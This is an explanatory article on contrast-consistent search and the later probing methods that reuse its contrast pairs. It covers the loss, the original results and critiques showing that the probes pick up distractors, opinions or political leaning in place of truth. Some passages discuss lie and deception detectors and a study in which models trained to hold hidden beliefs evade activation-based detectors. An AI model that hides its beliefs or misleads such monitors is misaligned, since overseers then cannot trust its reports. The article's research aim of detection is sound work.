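# Contrast pairs after contrast-consistent search: their reuse in representation reading and steering vectors

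## What is a contrast pair, and how did contrast-consistent search use it?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for telling from a language model's internal state whether a statement is true, without labelled examples of true and false statements. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns, Ye and colleagues, introduced it in December 2022. CCS compares the model's internal state on two texts that differ only in the answer given. Later methods for reading and steering language models also compare paired texts, which raises the question of whether their success shows that CCS works or only that a different technique works on the same kind of data.

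### Activations, directions and probes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token or, in some models, a missing one. The model has a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector, often several thousand numbers long, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers call this vector an activation, or a hidden state.

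A single number in an activation seldom corresponds to anything a person could name, so researchers often look for a direction instead. A direction is a vector with the same number of entries as the activation, along which some property of the text is thought to vary. To measure how far an activation lies along a direction, researchers multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. For the activation (2, −1, 3) and the direction (0.5, 0, 1), the result is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. If a direction for truth exists, true statements should get high results and false statements low ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the idea that models represent properties this way among the core hypotheses of their field.

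A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. The simplest kind, the linear probe, consists of a direction θ and a constant b. It turns an activation a into a probability:

p = σ(θ · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a score of 4 becomes about 0.98, and a score of −4 becomes about 0.02. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio with the first linear probes in 2016. It still uses linear probes as a baseline, with the score averaged over all the tokens of a text.

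Most early probing work looked for linguistic properties rather than truth. According to Barez and colleagues, the studies that made probes popular in the second half of the 2010s tested whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be recovered from a layer's activations, and often they could. But a model may not use all the information in its activations, and Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information alone. Similarly, a probe that separates true statements from false ones shows that the activations carry something that correlates with truth, but not that the model has beliefs.

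Researchers have also used directions found by probes to intervene on a model's hidden states and change what it does (*Why Linear Interpretability Works*, 2026). *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) distinguishes the direction needed for classification from the one needed for intervention. A classifier needs the direction perpendicular to the boundary between positive and negative examples. An intervention needs the direction in which an activation must move for the model to treat the property as reversed. These directions are the same when the property is uncorrelated with everything else in the data, but can differ otherwise. Schouten and Bloem point out that CCS mostly follows the classification approach.

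An ordinary probe needs labels. To train one for truth, a researcher collects statements, labels each as true or false, and adjusts θ and b until the probe's output agrees with the labels. This method doesn't work when nobody can supply the labels, which is the case Burns and colleagues wanted to address.

### One question, two texts

A contrast pair is two texts that are the same except for one controlled change. For example, appending each possible answer to a question gives the pair "Is the Pacific Ocean larger than the Atlantic? Yes" and "Is the Pacific Ocean larger than the Atlantic? No". Changing the last word also changes the truth value, because exactly one of the two answers is right. A script can produce the pair without information about which answer is right.

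Schouten and Bloem define contrast pairs for any property with two values, not only truth, as two inputs that differ primarily, and ideally exclusively, in the value of that property. The inputs don't have to be in question form; "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" also make a pair. The question format is still used, however. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), which compares ways to draw answers out of models without labels, including CCS, builds its pairs by appending "Yes" or "No" to a question about a claim.

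The original experiments often used answers other than "Yes" and "No" to form the pairs. For film reviews, Burns and colleagues asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative and appended "positive" or "negative". For news articles, they named two topics and appended "choice 1" or "choice 2". In a dataset about practical common sense, the two answers were complete sentences, so the members of a pair could differ in many words.

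The experimenters needed labels to write the questions about the news articles, even though CCS itself used none. Each article came with one correct topic out of several. To make a question with exactly one right answer, the experimenters took the correct topic, chose an incorrect one at random, and put the two in random order. For every dataset in the study, CCS received only the finished pairs, with nothing to indicate which member of each pair was true. This is the most important feature of CCS for comparing it with later methods.

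### The procedure

CCS begins by running the model on both texts of each pair and recording the last token's activations at a chosen layer, a(Yes) and a(No). Since the texts are identical up to the answer, these activations should differ in only two notable respects, which answer the text ends with and whether the text is true. Burns and colleagues wanted to find the second difference, but the first interferes. A probe that gave probability 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would meet CCS's only requirement, that the two texts in each pair get opposite and confident values, but would contain no information about truth.

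This is why the method normalises the two groups of texts separately. It computes the average activation over all the "Yes" texts, μ(Yes), and over all the "No" texts, μ(No), and subtracts each average from its own group:

a′(Yes) = a(Yes) − μ(Yes)

a′(No) = a(No) − μ(No)

Suppose, for example, that an activation had just two entries, one for the last word (5 for "Yes", −5 for "No") and one for truth (1 for true, −1 for false), and that "Yes" was the right answer to half of the questions. The average would then be (5, 0) for the "Yes" group and (−5, 0) for the "No" group. Subtracting each group's average from its activations would set the first entry to zero and leave the second unchanged, so a probe could find only truth. The subtraction depends on this mixture of answers. If "Yes" were right every time, the averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and subtracting them would remove truth as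 well as the word. Burns and colleagues also rescaled each group's activations, a step they considered less essential than the subtraction.

A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true. Write p(Yes) for its output on the "Yes" text and p(No) for its output on the "No" text. At the outset θ is random and the outputs mean nothing. What gives them meaning is the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, and it has two parts. The first is the consistency loss:

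L_cons = (p(Yes) − (1 − p(No)))²

It is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. On its own this condition is too easy to satisfy, because a probe that answers 0.5 to everything meets it perfectly. The second part, the confidence loss, penalises such a probe:

L_conf = min(p(Yes), p(No))²

The confidence loss pushes the smaller of the two probabilities toward zero, so the probe has to rule out one of the two answers. Burns and colleagues interpret this as a second law of logic, the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. The confidence loss is not enough on its own either, since a probe could satisfy it by calling both texts false. The full CCS loss is the sum of the consistency and confidence losses, averaged over all pairs.

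Suppose the probe assigns 0.8 to the "Yes" text about the oceans and 0.3 to the "No" text. The consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, and the total is 0.10. The table compares this example with other invented outputs.

| p(Yes) | p(No) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
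| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Training starts from a random direction and repeatedly adjusts θ and b to lower the loss. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times from different starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that again requires no labels.

To answer a question with the trained probe, CCS combines the two outputs. Both p(Yes) and 1 − p(No) estimate the probability that the answer is yes, and since they need not agree exactly, the method takes their average:

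p(answer is yes) = ½ (p(Yes) + 1 − p(No))

In the worked example this comes to ½ (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.75, which is above one half, so the prediction is yes.

CCS sorts answers into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group holds the true ones, so a high probe output may mean either "true" or "false". The first two rows of the table have the same loss, although they give opposite answers to the question. Swapping the outputs within a pair changes neither part of the loss, and reversing the signs of θ and b makes this swap in every pair whose probabilities add up to one. Schouten and Bloem use a later version of the confidence loss that also counts a probability near one as confident. Under that version, the reversed probe always has the same loss as the original.

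Burns and colleagues described a way to tell, in principle, which group is true without using labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement and joining them with "or" makes a true one. The groups that these joined statements fall into would show which group is which. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues instead scored each set of predictions both ways round and reported the higher accuracy, so the true labels of the test questions decided the sign. One choice between two options for a whole test set conveys very little information, but it guarantees that CCS never scores below 50%, and it inflates the reported accuracy most on the datasets where the method fails.

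### What Burns and colleagues measured

The experiments used six language models, all older than ChatGPT, and ten datasets. The datasets covered sentiment, news topics, reading comprehension, whether one sentence follows from another, and choosing the likelier ending of a story. The experimenters took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from one), used 60% for training and 40% for testing, and phrased the questions in about nine ways.

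"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared CCS with two other methods. In calibrated zero-shot prompting, the experimenter asks the model the question, compares the probabilities it assigns to the two answers, and shifts the threshold so that each answer is predicted equally often. Logistic regression is a linear probe trained with labels on the same kind of activations as CCS, and it serves as a ceiling. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

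| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression (labelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The average excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS beat zero-shot prompting by an average of four points, the result reported in the paper's abstract. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of such averages at about 0.8 points at most, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But CCS did worse than prompting on RoBERTa and slightly better on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, and T5 alone accounted for well over half of the average gain. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much as that of prompting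 (a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1), which the paper describes as cutting prompt sensitivity in half.

CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot prompting and the labelled probe. The remaining twelve points are hard to interpret. Labels can also teach a probe what a particular dataset counts as a correct answer, which a method without labels can't learn, so not all of the remaining gap is knowledge that CCS failed to find.

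The comparison with zero-shot prompting would mean little if CCS only recovered what the model was going to output anyway, so several further tests addressed this possibility. The best known test preceded each question with a misleading passage of questions and absurd answers, such as that human life expectancy in the United States is 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The hope was that a model would imitate these wrong answers while its activations still distinguished true from false. The results on UnifiedQA were consistent with this. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

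"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" itself qualifies this finding. A passage with correct answers in place of the absurd ones had much the same effect on the models, so the drop may come from the unusual input rather than from imitating falsehoods. The effect was also largely confined to UnifiedQA. Zero-shot accuracy on the other four models in the mean changed by about three points at most, and it rose on two of them. Within UnifiedQA, the robust result came from the encoder, the part that reads the input. With activations from the decoder, the part that produces the output, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as that of prompting. The test is evidence that activations early in the computation can be more reliable than the output, but it is a weak test of whether CCS can identify the truth when a model gives a false answer.

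A less famous experiment with DeBERTa shows more clearly that the information CCS finds does not have to come from the model's answers. The experiment used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words, and gave it Amazon reviews with no word masked and the label in the middle of the text instead of at the end. Nothing in this setup required the model to produce a useful output. A version of zero-shot prompting adapted to the setup reached 71.6% accuracy, while CCS reached 93.7%. The result is little evidence about harder questions, because sentiment in product reviews is easy to detect.

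Burns and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others, normalising each dataset separately. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, marginally better than probes trained and tested on the same data. They took this as a sign that models may have a task-independent representation of truth. They also tested two simpler variants, one based on principal component analysis and one on clustering, which were nearly as accurate as CCS.

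### What the authors claimed for the method

A language model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and one trained to produce text people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns and colleagues proposed to get around this problem by finding "latent knowledge" directly in a model's activations, without using human labels or the model's outputs. They called their results an initial step toward discovering what language models know, as distinct from what they say, even when nobody has the correct answers.

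According to the paper, contrast-consistent search works only if the model's activations contain a direction that separates true inputs from false ones. The model must therefore be able to judge whether an input is true, and must actually do so while processing it. The paper leaves open when these conditions hold, and it does not evaluate the method on models that lie, for lack of a suitable test. It still argues that truth is a promising target, because few other features of a text take opposite values for a statement and its negation.

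Burns explained the larger goal in a companion post for researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. He argued that with future models that know more than people do, human feedback will stop working once people cannot evaluate the answers. For a method that uses no feedback, however, questions people can check are not obviously different from questions they cannot, so success on the first kind might be evidence that the method works on the second. He expected that even a far more capable model would represent only a few "truth-like" features, such as what is true and what a human would say. He thought a method like CCS could find all of them, and that further conditions, also without labels, could identify the right one. For instance, on questions where people are known to have no opinion, the feature for what a human would say should be near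 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should not.

There are two claims here, and one is much broader than the other. The narrower claim is that one can use a model's activations to classify answers as true or false with surprisingly high accuracy, without labels. The broader claim is that this offers a way to find out what a model knows, as opposed to what people believe, on questions that no person can check. Only a method that uses no labels can support the broader claim, so later results can vindicate CCS only if they were also obtained without labels.

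Burns wrote that the paper did not show that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, that CCS could distinguish a model's beliefs from what a human would say, or that it could recover knowledge beyond the human level. He described the method as a prototype that still sometimes did no better than chance. In the discussion under the post, he put the probability that a superhuman model would represent truth in the way he needed, either by default or after some easy modification, at roughly 75 to 80 percent. He worried that CCS would find some other truth-like feature, which he called likely to be a problem by default. Later critics found that it could even pick out features that have nothing to do with truth.

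## Why did contrast-consistent search fail to find what a model knows?

The case for CCS assumed that few features of a text take opposite values for a statement and its negation, and that what the model knows is one of them. Critics doubted this within months. In a March 2023 forum post, *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, Fabien Roger constructed several probes that all had a low CCS loss and high accuracy, so a low loss did not single out one probe even on data where the method worked. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, published that July, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth. They argued that consistency alone can't identify knowledge. A reader who takes every claim in a novel for fact can be just as consistent about statements and their negations as a reader who knows the novel is fiction.

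In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) review both objections and add two theorems and a series of experiments. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, and they had wanted CCS to succeed. They write in a companion post that they spent a lot of time trying to use it to build a deception detector, which would compare what a model knows with what it claims.

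### Any yes-no feature can satisfy the loss

The first theorem starts with any rule h that sorts questions into two groups, coded 1 and 0. The rule can be anything, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Now imagine a probe that outputs h on the "Yes" text of each pair and 1 − h on the "No" text. Putting these outputs into the two parts of the CCS loss gives

L_cons = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0

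L_conf = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always zero. The probe's answer to the question is ½ (h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h, so it depends only on the arbitrary rule. The table applies the animal rule to four invented questions.

| Question | Right answer | Mentions an animal (h) | p(Yes) | p(No) | CCS loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
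| Can pigs fly? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is the moon a star? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe gets two of the four questions right, no better than guessing, but its loss is zero. A probe that tracked truth would also have a loss of zero, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the one that tracks truth.

The second theorem covers trained probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1 because the sigmoid function only approaches these values. It uses a corrected confidence loss that also counts outputs near 1 as confident. Roger had noticed that under the original loss, a probe forced to give every text the same output does best at 0.4, although nothing justifies a preference for low values. With the correction, replacing p with 1 − p on both texts of each pair, for any set of questions, leaves a trained probe's loss unchanged. For example,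 outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7. The consistency loss stays at 0.01 and the corrected confidence loss at 0.2² = 0.04, but the answer changes from yes (0.75) to no (0.25).

Burns and colleagues had acknowledged only that the loss cannot distinguish a set of answers from the same set with every answer reversed, an ambiguity that a few labelled examples could settle. According to the second theorem, the loss also leaves open which questions belong in the same group. This gap is much larger because a few labelled examples could not settle it.

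Both theorems concern a probe's outputs. They do not show that a linear probe could compute such outputs from a model's activations, or that training would find such a probe. Which probe CCS finds depends on inductive biases, meaning everything besides the loss that favours some solutions over others, such as the prompt, the model and the training algorithm. Farquhar and colleagues think the burden of proof is on those who claim that linear probes find knowledge, since nobody has given a theoretical reason why they should find it and not many other things as well. The theorems leave open what linear probes find in practice, but they do establish that where CCS succeeds, the logic of its loss can't be the explanation.

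### Banana and shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on three of the datasets from the original study and three models: T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They compared it with two standard methods that also work without labels. Both start from difference vectors, the activation on one member of a pair minus the activation on the other. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these vectors vary most and classifies each question by which side of zero its vector falls on. K-means sorts the vectors into two clusters. The researchers ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run, not only the one with the lowest loss.

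In the simplest experiment, each pair consisted of the same film review ending in "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. The experimenters then added a meaningless word to the end of both texts, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. CCS, PCA and k-means had all classified the unaltered reviews well on Chinchilla. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The CCS runs split into two groups, and a substantial number identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

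The effect varied with the model and the dataset. When the task was to identify a short text's topic, PCA and k-means still found the right answers on Chinchilla despite the extra words, while CCS sometimes found the answers and sometimes the words. The extra words had less effect on the instruction-trained T5, though some CCS runs on it still learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed". The methods therefore don't always pick up an irrelevant word, but nothing in them prevents this when the word is the most prominent feature of the data.

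A commenter on the companion post pointed out that the result looked impossible. Both texts in a pair end with the same added word, so a probe that detected "Banana" would give both texts the same output, which would maximize its consistency loss. To satisfy the loss, the probe would have to output a high value for "positive. Banana" and "negative. Shed" and a low value for the other two combinations. This is an exclusive or (XOR) of the label and the word, and no linear probe can compute an XOR from two features stored along separate directions.

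Rohin Shah, a co-author, answered that the model had already done the computation. If the activations also contain a direction for the combination of label and word, a linear probe can read it. Normalisation doesn't remove this direction. The table shows why, using an activation with three entries: one for the label (1 for "positive", −1 for "negative"), one for the word (1 for "Banana", −1 for "Shed") and one for their product.

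| Text ends with | Activation (label, word, product) | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| negative. Banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| positive. Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative. Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

Subtracting each group's average, (1, 0, 0) for the "positive" texts and (−1, 0, 0) for the "negative" texts, sets the first entry, the label, to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. The third entry has opposite values within each pair, as the consistency loss requires, and its value on the "positive" text shows which word the pair contains.

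The commenter found it shocking that models would routinely store such combinations. Shah said his unpublished plots supported the claim, but he presented its extension to other features as speculation. The commenter ran experiments to prove Shah wrong, concluded that he was right, and in January 2024 published *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, which also notes that truth itself is an XOR in a contrast pair. A text is true when its final label, "positive" or "negative", matches the sentiment of the review, so truth is the product of the label and the sentiment. The direction CCS is supposed to find has the same form as the one it found here, and normalisation can't remove one and keep the other.

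### Other people's opinions, and the choice of prompt

Farquhar and colleagues next tried distractions more likely to occur in real datasets than an appended "Banana". They introduced a character called Alice, described as an expert on film reviews, and stated a randomly chosen opinion of hers about each review. When applied to Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the sentiment of the review, and this time the CCS runs mostly agreed with one another. Stating her opinion once was enough to produce this pattern in Chinchilla and T5, but the instruction-trained T5 showed it only after several repetitions.

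There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, the prompt also claimed that "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers", which made Alice's answer a likely continuation for a model that predicts text. Second, the probes may not have tracked an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues mention that a feature for whether the word in Alice's statement matches the final word of the text would explain the results equally well.

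A further experiment with Chinchilla, in which the task was to choose the topic of a short text, removed this clue by never stating Alice's opinion on the text. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company, when she answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, while staying accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate on both, although plots of the activations showed that Alice's answers formed visible groups on this task too. The instruction-trained T5 was accurate with every method.

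The last test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with no added distraction. Each prompt asked whether a given answer was true or false. Accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with the plain prompt. It rose when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid popular myths, whether or not the prompt also attributed the answers to a careful professor. The improvement was largest for PCA and k-means. Differences were less systematic on the other two models, and most results on T5 were at chance.

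Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the methods can't be detecting knowledge, since an instruction to read literally shouldn't change what a model knows. One could object that the instruction changes whether the model evaluates the answer while reading it, which Burns and colleagues had named as a condition for CCS to work. Either way, someone without the right answers can't tell which prompt brings out the model's knowledge.

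### Credences and disagreements

Farquhar and colleagues also report experiments that did not work. They tried to show that CCS can discover other people's beliefs, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. They suggest that Chinchilla may have been too weak, that their code may have had a bug, or that the probes didn't carry over from the training statements to the test statements. All of them became less confident in the hypothesis, though most still put its probability at 90 to 95 percent and one put it at 75 percent.

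In a poll, five of the authors put the probability that CCS will not directly help in aligning AI systems at more than 95%. They put it at 70% for the wider family of methods that search for knowledge through consistency, without labels. The theorems and experiments support the first estimate much more directly than the second. The second rests mainly on an argument that future models will probably be able to simulate many other agents and represent what each of them believes. Those beliefs would also be consistent, so a stricter consistency test would not rule them out.

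Burns had expected a capable model to represent only a few truth-like features, which one could list and check. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, for different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. They see their main disagreement with Burns and colleagues as whether there is any evidence that the features CCS recovers include the model's own knowledge. CCS could reach the same accuracy by recovering the beliefs of a simulated person who agrees with the human labels on most test questions. Farquhar and colleagues would change their minds if they saw a demonstration that models store their own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, an unlabelled loss whose logic picks out the model's own knowledge, or an objective way to check that a set of recovered features includes that knowledge.

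One commenter thought CCS had nothing to find in a model like Chinchilla, because a model trained only to predict human text contains simulations of people and no separate knowledge of its own. If so, the failure of CCS on Chinchilla is weak evidence about whether it would fail on models whose later training encourages one stable persona.

Burns read drafts of the critique and has continued to work on methods without labels. He co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which proposes labelling a dataset by searching for answers that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. This method keeps the aim of CCS but replaces the probe and the loss. It beat CCS by 77% to 67% on mathematics problems, by 90.9% to 63% on TruthfulQA, and by 68% to 53% on judgements of which response is better, even though the CCS figures come from the best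 layer and the better of the two possible signs.

### When most of the answers are the same

In the original experiments, "yes" was the right answer about as often as "no". Researchers trying to replicate the paper noticed that CCS depends on this balance, and showed in a forum post that it works less well with even a partial imbalance.

Suppose "yes" is the right answer to only the first of three questions. Along the direction for truth, the "Yes" text lies 1 unit above the "No" text for the first question, 6 units below it for the second, and 1 unit below it for the third. The signs of these differences (1, −6 and −1) give the right answer every time. But normalisation subtracts the average difference, −2, which leaves 3, −4 and 1. The third difference now has the wrong sign, so even a probe that has found the exact direction for truth answers only two of the three questions correctly.

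To see how much this matters in practice, the replicators took some of the original datasets and models and discarded examples with one of the two answers to unbalance the data. On film reviews, accuracy fell as the imbalance grew. It fell less on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and on some datasets CCS was surprisingly robust. The replicators still judged the damage large enough to seriously hamper use of the method. Balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers, so CCS had been relying on labels indirectly. Imbalance is also likely in the applications where nobody has the answers. For example, hopefully almost none of the plans an AI system proposes would be catastrophic, so a dataset asking whether each plan is catastrophic would consist almost entirely of cases where the answer is no.

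### Results on newer models

In February 2026 Roger and four co-authors returned to these weaknesses in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS and a range of alternatives on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, a family of open models from 2024. The paper compares methods that use no labels, such as CCS, PCA and prompting, with methods that learn from labels on an easy task in the hope that what they learn carries over to a hard one.

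The first set of tests added distractions to mathematics problems in which the model had to judge which of two solutions was more correct. When the prompt attributed one of the solutions, chosen at random, to a professor, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of a random solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense by less than 2. Distractions thus seem to reduce accuracy more when they are more prominent to the model, as the experiments with Chinchilla had suggested.

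Other tests used datasets that already contained two competing features, so nothing had to be inserted. One dataset consisted of claims by politicians, labelled for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a claim was correct, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better than factual correctness. The only exceptions were probes that combined many principal components. On comments from news sites, nearly every method detected toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. These results are stronger evidence than the "Banana" and Alice tests that the problem would arise in ordinary use.

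The tests of imbalance only partly supported the argument about normalisation. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when every solution in the training set was correct, as the argument predicts. When every solution was incorrect, they did as well as on balanced data or better, although normalisation should have removed the truth signal in this case too. The authors call this result surprising and do not explain it.

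Their more realistic test was to rank safe and malicious sequences of computer commands. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method without labels scored above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller. In a post about the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add that the methods without labels had done poorly even on balanced data, partly because they picked up features such as answer length.

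A last test mixed mathematics problems with political statements that have no objectively right answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but all the methods were about equally confident about both. CCS mostly learned to tell the two kinds of text apart. Canavan and colleagues report that a prompting method that builds on the model's own earlier answers classified all the politically liberal statements as correct.

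### Faults of the loss, of the pairs, and of working without labels

The consistency loss, the part of CCS meant to capture logic, contributes little to its accuracy. Schouten and Bloem trained probes with each part of the loss separately on five datasets where CCS works well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone, close to that of the full method, and between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone. They suggest that this is because confident outputs require large scores, and a direction of fixed length gives large scores only where the activations vary a lot. The confidence loss therefore pulls the probe toward the directions of greatest variation, which are the most prominent features of the data.

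This fault can be partly repaired. Schouten and Bloem replace the loss with a requirement that the two activations in a pair cancel along the direction, relative to how much the activations vary along it. An exact calculation then finds the best direction, with no random starting point. Their method matches the accuracy of CCS and removes the variation between runs. An earlier modification by Fry and colleagues in 2023 also improved accuracy, but the probe's outputs clustered around 0.5, so they are hard to read as probabilities. Neither change helps distinguish truth from other consistent features. In the "Banana" example, the product of label and word cancels perfectly within each pair, so it meets the new requirement just as well as truth does.

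Adding more tests of consistency runs into the same difficulty. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, take a harmless statement and a harmful opposite, append "Yes" and "No" to each, and check whether a CCS probe treats the four texts coherently. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is

CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

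The index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the probe gives the two "Yes" texts 0.92 and 0.14 and the two "No" texts 0.08 and 0.86, the index is about 0.20. If it gives the "Yes" texts 0.85 and 0.88 and the "No" texts 0.15 and 0.12, the index is about 0.77. On the larger of the 16 models Sadiekh and colleagues tested, replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed the index by 0.32 on average, so the probes respond to negation and not just to sentence structure. They stress that their aim was to evaluate probes, not to make them more accurate. Their test can expose an incoherent probe, but a probe for what most people find acceptable would also pass it.

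The pairs cause a different set of faults, which PCA and k-means share because they work on the same difference vectors. A contrast pair is meant to isolate truth, but it also isolates anything else that combines with the answer as truth does, such as agreement with Alice. Normalisation adds the dependence on balanced answers. In 2024 Laurito and colleagues proposed reducing the influence of prominent distractions by sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested this on the mathematics problems with the professor's answer and found no appreciable improvement in either CCS or PCA. Choosing better pairs would help more, but as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes, even CCS needs someone to construct datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

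Without labels, however, nobody can tell whether the chosen pairs were good enough. Evaluations of CCS have repeatedly used labels to make choices that the method leaves open. Burns and colleagues used them to decide which group of answers was the true one, and later comparisons also used them to choose the layer. A user without labels would have to guess, and the right guess can change with the context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS usually did better than chance when the question stood alone, but usually did worse than chance after a long conversation, on questions related to that conversation. A probe whose sign was right at the start can therefore give mostly wrong answers later, and a user without labels would not know.

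Labels can help only where people can supply them. Logistic regression, which uses labels, worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but they measured its accuracy on its training examples, which inflates the result. Labels from an easy task did not stop probes from confusing political leaning with factual correctness. Labels also record what people believe, which may differ from what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which he had verified in their written reasoning. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

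## How much of the method's accuracy came from the pairs, and how much from the search?

CCS often gave correct answers, although the logic of its loss can't explain why. The method first builds contrast pairs and normalises them, then searches the normalised data for a direction with a low loss. If another search does equally well on the same pairs, the loss contributes little to the accuracy. Burns and colleagues tried two other searches in the paper that introduced CCS, and critics later used the results to argue that the pairs mattered much more than the loss.

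### Two searches that drop the loss

Both searches use difference vectors, computed from the normalised activations:

d = a′(Yes) − a′(No)

The subtraction cancels what the two texts share, and normalisation has already removed the effect of the answer word, so the difference should mostly concern truth. The difference vectors should therefore form two groups, pointing one way along the truth direction when "Yes" is right and the opposite way when "No" is right. Burns and colleagues called this approach contrastive representation clustering and tried two ways of finding the groups.

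The simpler method is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the difference vectors vary most, called the top principal component. The sign of each difference vector's score along that direction gives the answer to its question. The direction can be computed exactly, without a random starting point or training.

One drawback is that variance depends on scale. Suppose a model's activations were ten times larger along some direction and the next layer divided them by ten. The model would behave exactly as before, but this direction might now become the top principal component. The second search, bimodal salience search, avoids the problem by looking for a direction along which the scores form two tight groups on either side of zero. It minimises

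L(θ) = (variance of scores below 0 + variance of scores at or above 0) / variance of all scores

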